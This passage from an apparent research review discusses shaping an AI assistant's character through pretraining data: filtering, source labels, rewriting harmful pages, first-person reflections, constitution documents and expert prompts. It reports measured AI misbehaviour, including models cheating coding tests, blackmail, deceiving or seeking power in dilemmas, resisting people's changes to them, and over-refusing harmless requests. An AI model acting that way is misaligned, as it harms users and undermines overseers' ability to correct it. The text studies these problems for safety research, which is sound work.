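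Testing this properly would take base models whose training data differs in only one kind of text, identical post-training, and then further training on harmless text about several subjects. Elasticity predicts that the original differences would grow again during that further training. Tice and colleagues came closest to this test, and the differences between their assistants generally stayed the same. However, they tried only two kinds of further training on one family of models.

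## Choosing between removing, labelling and adding text

A developer who traces an unwanted trait to the corpus can remove the text responsible, label it, or add other text to counter it. In the mixture formula, removal shrinks an author's share of the corpus, labelling makes the author easier to recognise, and adding text introduces a new author. The developer can also leave the corpus alone and try to prompt the model to write like a better author it can already imitate.

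### Removing text

Developers already routinely remove some kinds of text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered out "not safe for work" pages and removed sensitive personal information from all its pretraining data. Reflection plans to add filters for specific harms.

Removal should work best on rare knowledge. If only a few hundred pages explain how to make a certain poison, a model that never trains on them may never learn the recipe. A disposition such as distrust of doctors is probably learned from far more pages, many of which never state it.

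In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing harmful text makes a model safer. They scored web pages for harm from 0 (safest) to 5, then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the pages and another on only those that scored 0. Both models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and a short round of training on school mathematics. Afterwards, the model trained on all the pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on pages that scored 0 complied with 43.8%.

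Maini and colleagues think a model that has never read harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result resembles the 4chan experiment, in which training on some hostile text made a model easier to correct. Sam, Goyal and colleagues, most of them from the same team, reported a similar result in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The model trained on only safe pages was the least safe of their base models.

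The model trained without the harmful pages also answered fewer trivia questions correctly, 6.0% compared with 12.7% for a model trained from the start on a corpus that included rewritten versions of those pages. The removed pages may have contained many ordinary facts, although the rewritten pages could also have been easier to learn from.

Filters make this loss worse by removing harmless pages. Minder and colleagues took 975 documents that the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* had given its worst score and checked them with a stronger model. The stronger model gave only 2.7% of them the same score and rated 61% as benign. Documents that the classifier typically misjudged included source code, records of who owns a web address, and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle dangerous chemicals.

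A filter that removed every page recommending ice for burns would raise the share of pages recommending water. But a model trained on the filtered text might not learn that many people use ice, or why, and so might be worse at persuading a worried parent not to use it. A crude filter could also remove leaflets that mention ice to warn against it.

### The objection about AI risk

Removing text about dangerous AI raises a similar problem. Much of what a model could learn about why an AI's action is harmful comes from writing on AI risk. Suppose a model discovers during reinforcement learning that it can pass coding tests by cheating. If it has read about such cheating, it may recognise what it is doing. A model that hasn't may be less likely to try cheating, but also less likely to recognise or correct it. Developers also want models to help with safety research and advise officials, which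 models can't do well if they know little about AI risk.

People who favour adding text largely accept this objection. They would keep the writing about dangerous AIs and give the Assistant a different character to follow. The comparison by Tice and colleagues supports them, since adding documents about aligned AIs reduced misaligned choices much more than removing most text about AI did. It is still unclear how much understanding a filtered model loses, and ordinary tests of ability are unlikely to settle this.

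Adding text may also have a drawback. Today, a mistake in post-training sometimes makes a model so broadly malicious that testers can hardly miss it. If pretraining had taught the model to expect a kind and honest Assistant, the same mistake might produce a narrower fault that is harder to notice.

Filtering is still useful as an experiment. If a model trained without stories about power-hungry AIs seeks power anyway, imitation of those stories becomes a much less likely explanation.

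### Labelling text

Suppose a classifier checks the 100 passages about burns from the earlier example, 70 recommending water and 30 recommending ice. It flags 24 of the passages recommending ice and, by mistake, 7 of those recommending water. Removing the flagged passages leaves 63 for water and 6 for ice, so the model should recommend water 63/69, or 91%, of the time. If the developer labels the flagged passages instead, the model should still recommend water 91% of the time when the label is absent, but only 7/31, or 23%, of the time when it is present. Labelling gives the same improvement as removal, and the model still learns what people who recommend ice say.

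This calculation assumes that the model relies only on the label. But the model can also recognise those authors by their style, so a prompt that begins "hun" might make it write like them even without the label.

In 2023, Korbak and others labelled pretraining text according to scores meant to reflect human preferences, so that a developer could later ask the model for the preferred kind. Maini and colleagues report that the resulting models, which had about 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models corrected by fine-tuning.

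A page's web address is an easier label to obtain, because most crawls already record it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the page's text. They left the domains out for the last 10%, because models trained with them throughout did badly without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens.

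Developers can then put a web address in the prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly without an address, 53.6% with a 4chan address and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. The model might have learned that the trivia site is reliable, or that such sites contain short questions with short answers. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, which suggests that the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token, which marked useful biographies but had no meaning of its own, had a similar effect.

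Later tests disagree about which labels help:

- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference, although Gao and colleagues had reported success with topics written by a model.
- *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that full addresses helped more than domains alone. The rest of an address often names the topic.
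- *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading from a short prompt, and did about as well as other models when the prompt was longer.

The problem with short prompts matters for assistants because many people ask one-line questions. A model that has learned to rely on labels may have had less training in inferring context from a few words.

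### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful pages to keep the information and explain the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone politely refuses a request, and then wrote articles that drew moral lessons from those dialogues. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after the round of mathematics training:

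| Training text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Finally, they combined rewriting with labels by inserting a special marker at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, the software keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. This cut compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they used the marker only in post-training. The model apparently needed to learn the association early.

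Sam and colleagues varied when these changes began. The marker worked best when it was present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when training on the rewritten text began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting earlier also meant training on more rewritten text, but the amount can't fully explain the results, because models trained on more of it weren't consistently safer.

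Studies disagree about the loss in helpfulness. Maini and colleagues found little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. When Minder and colleagues tested the released model on other questions, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of the released model's caution therefore came from its post-training.

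### Adding a persona from the first token

None of these methods shows the model the character that the Assistant is supposed to have. Minder and colleagues tried to supply one throughout pretraining, in four steps:

1. They wrote a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power.
2. They selected about 10% of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. These included every document that the classifier had flagged as harmful and a random set of benign ones with the same number of tokens.
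3. A language model read each document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reaction to it, guided by the constitution. On a forum thread about burns, for instance, the reaction might object that the advice could hurt a child. These reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training mix.
4. They pretrained models on the documents and the reflections, with a special marker before each reflection. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the Assistant answered in the same voice and after the same marker.

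The software prevented the model from using a reflection when predicting later text, so documents continued as if the reflection weren't there. The model could therefore learn the new persona without learning that web pages normally contain such reflections.

The researchers compared versions of each model trained with reflections from the start, only in midtraining, at both stages or not at all, and gave all versions the same post-training. One model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The other had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. One test presented dilemmas in which an AI could deceive people or seek power. In the smaller model, introducing reflections at the first token reduced risky choices by about 4 points more than introducing them in midtraining. In the larger model, the difference was 19 points.

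This is the best evidence so far that early text can shape an assistant's values more than late text. But the larger model also had more training tokens and more reflections, so we can't attribute the growth to size alone. The midtraining version also differed in more than timing, because its last stage replaced the usual final stage of pretraining and trained the model only on writing reflections. The error bars don't include differences between training runs.

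Writing the reflections in the first person seems to matter. In experiments on the smaller model, versions with summaries or third-person comments scored close to a model with no reflections on a test of the constitution. If the model had learned only facts about right and wrong, changing the grammatical person should have made less difference.

**The persona needed matching post-training.** When Minder and colleagues post-trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, the extra benefit on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Testing only the base models would also have understated the effect of early reflections. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with early reflections made risky choices only 2.8 points less often than the model without them, but after post-training the gap was 18.2 points.

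Starting early didn't help with everything. Midtraining was enough to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks. On dilemmas about whether an AI should accept people's changes to it, the model without reflections made the fewest risky choices. A persona with firm values may be more likely to defend them, though the study didn't test this.

Further training on chemistry texts weakened all the models' values, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. The chemistry training also raised compliance with direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the new data brought the rate back to about 2%.

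Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining one of the larger models (6,300). Pretraining a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text would take about ten times as many GPU-hours, so writing the same reflections would add only about 20% to the pretraining compute.

### Documents about a constitution

Anthropic adds text after pretraining. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution greatly reduced blackmail.

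Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote documents about Claude as questions and answers. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the rewritten versions. The researchers suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas chats mainly teach them how to behave. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the Assistant makes things up.

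Conversations helped more when they included good reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A three-million-token set of conversations in which the AI advised users facing a dilemma worked about as well as a set 28 times larger that resembled the test, and did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

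Training text that closely resembles the test is therefore risky, because it can remove the symptom that testers know how to measure and leave related faults in place. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiment, documents about aligned AIs had little consistent effect beyond familiar dilemmas. Even after training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully taken on the character.

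### Asking for an expert

The cheapest remedy is to tell a model to answer as an expert. In the mixture formula, the most this can add to accuracy is

gain = (1 − w) × (expert accuracy − non-expert accuracy)

where w is the probability that the model would have answered as an expert anyway. In the burns example, experts recommend water 95% of the time and others 40%. A base model with w at 0.3 could improve by 38.5 points, from 56.5% to 95%. An assistant whose post-training has already raised w to 0.9 could gain only 5.5 points. The prompt can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so it can't raise accuracy above 95%.

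Tests with related cues fit this pattern. The "Professor Smith" prompt greatly improved an older model's answers to questions about popular misconceptions, where better answers were available. Gao and colleagues invented a web address to suit each of ten general tests, such as a quiz site for factual questions. Adding these addresses raised an ordinary base model's average score only from 55.7% to 55.8%, and raised the average for the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%. The prompts already contained five worked examples, which may have provided most of the useful information.

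These results come from base models, and a web address is a weaker instruction than "answer as a burns specialist". A developer should therefore test the prompt on the assistant in question and score the accuracy of its answers separately from their tone, because an expert prompt could easily make a wrong answer sound more authoritative.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Main cost | Best evidence | Typical failure |
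|---|---|---|---|
| Remove text | Classifying the corpus and training a new model | Strongest case is for rare, dangerous knowledge | The model loses useful facts and handles harmful requests worse |
| Label sources | Almost nothing if the crawl kept web addresses, but needs a new model | Same test average with a third less data | Weaker inferences from short prompts |
| Rewrite and mark harmful text | Writing up to 100 billion tokens and training a new model | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.8% to about 8% | Refusing harmless requests |
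| Add reflections from the start | 13,000 GPU-hours of writing, plus pretraining | 18 points fewer risky choices than with no reflections | Little effect without matching post-training |
| Add documents later | Millions of tokens of writing and a short training run | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Better behaviour only in situations like those in the documents |
| Ask for an expert | A few words in each prompt | Large gains on misconceptions in an older model | A more confident tone with the same errors |

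The percentages come from different tests, so they don't rank the remedies.

### A case with a small budget

Suppose a health charity has 1,000 GPU-hours and an open base model with three billion parameters. It has turned the model into an assistant that agrees 20% of the time with claims that doctors hide cheap cures. Removing pages from the old corpus won't change a model already trained on them, and 1,000 GPU-hours is far too little to pretrain a new one.

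The charity should try a prompt first, because it costs almost nothing. It could ask 500 medical questions, in both formal and chatty language, with and without an instruction to answer as a careful clinician. With this many questions, a difference of less than about five percentage points could be due to chance. If agreement falls to 5% in both styles, the prompt may be enough. If it falls only for formal questions, the prompt doesn't work for many of the people who need it.

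The next step would be to add documents about an assistant that weighs medical evidence carefully and explains its reasons, followed by conversations in the same voice. At the rate Minder and colleagues produced their reflections, writing 30 million tokens of documents would take about 140 GPU-hours. They used about 160 more GPU-hours to write over 480,000 conversations. Training a model of this size on the documents should take less than one GPU-hour, so there would be time to train a control model and repeat the runs several times. The control should be trained on the same amount of neutral health text and then on the same conversations.

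The documents have failed if the control improves just as much, or if agreement falls only on questions that resemble the documents. The charity should therefore keep some subjects, such as vaccines, out of the new text and use them only for testing. It should also count refusals, since an assistant that declines every medical question would score perfectly. Finally, it should check whether the gap between the two models remains after further training on something harmless.

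If the documents fail, the charity could ask whoever trains its next base model to include reflections from the start. A pilot on a small model might wrongly suggest that this isn't worthwhile. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, early reflections reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points in the smaller model but by 18.2 points in the larger one.
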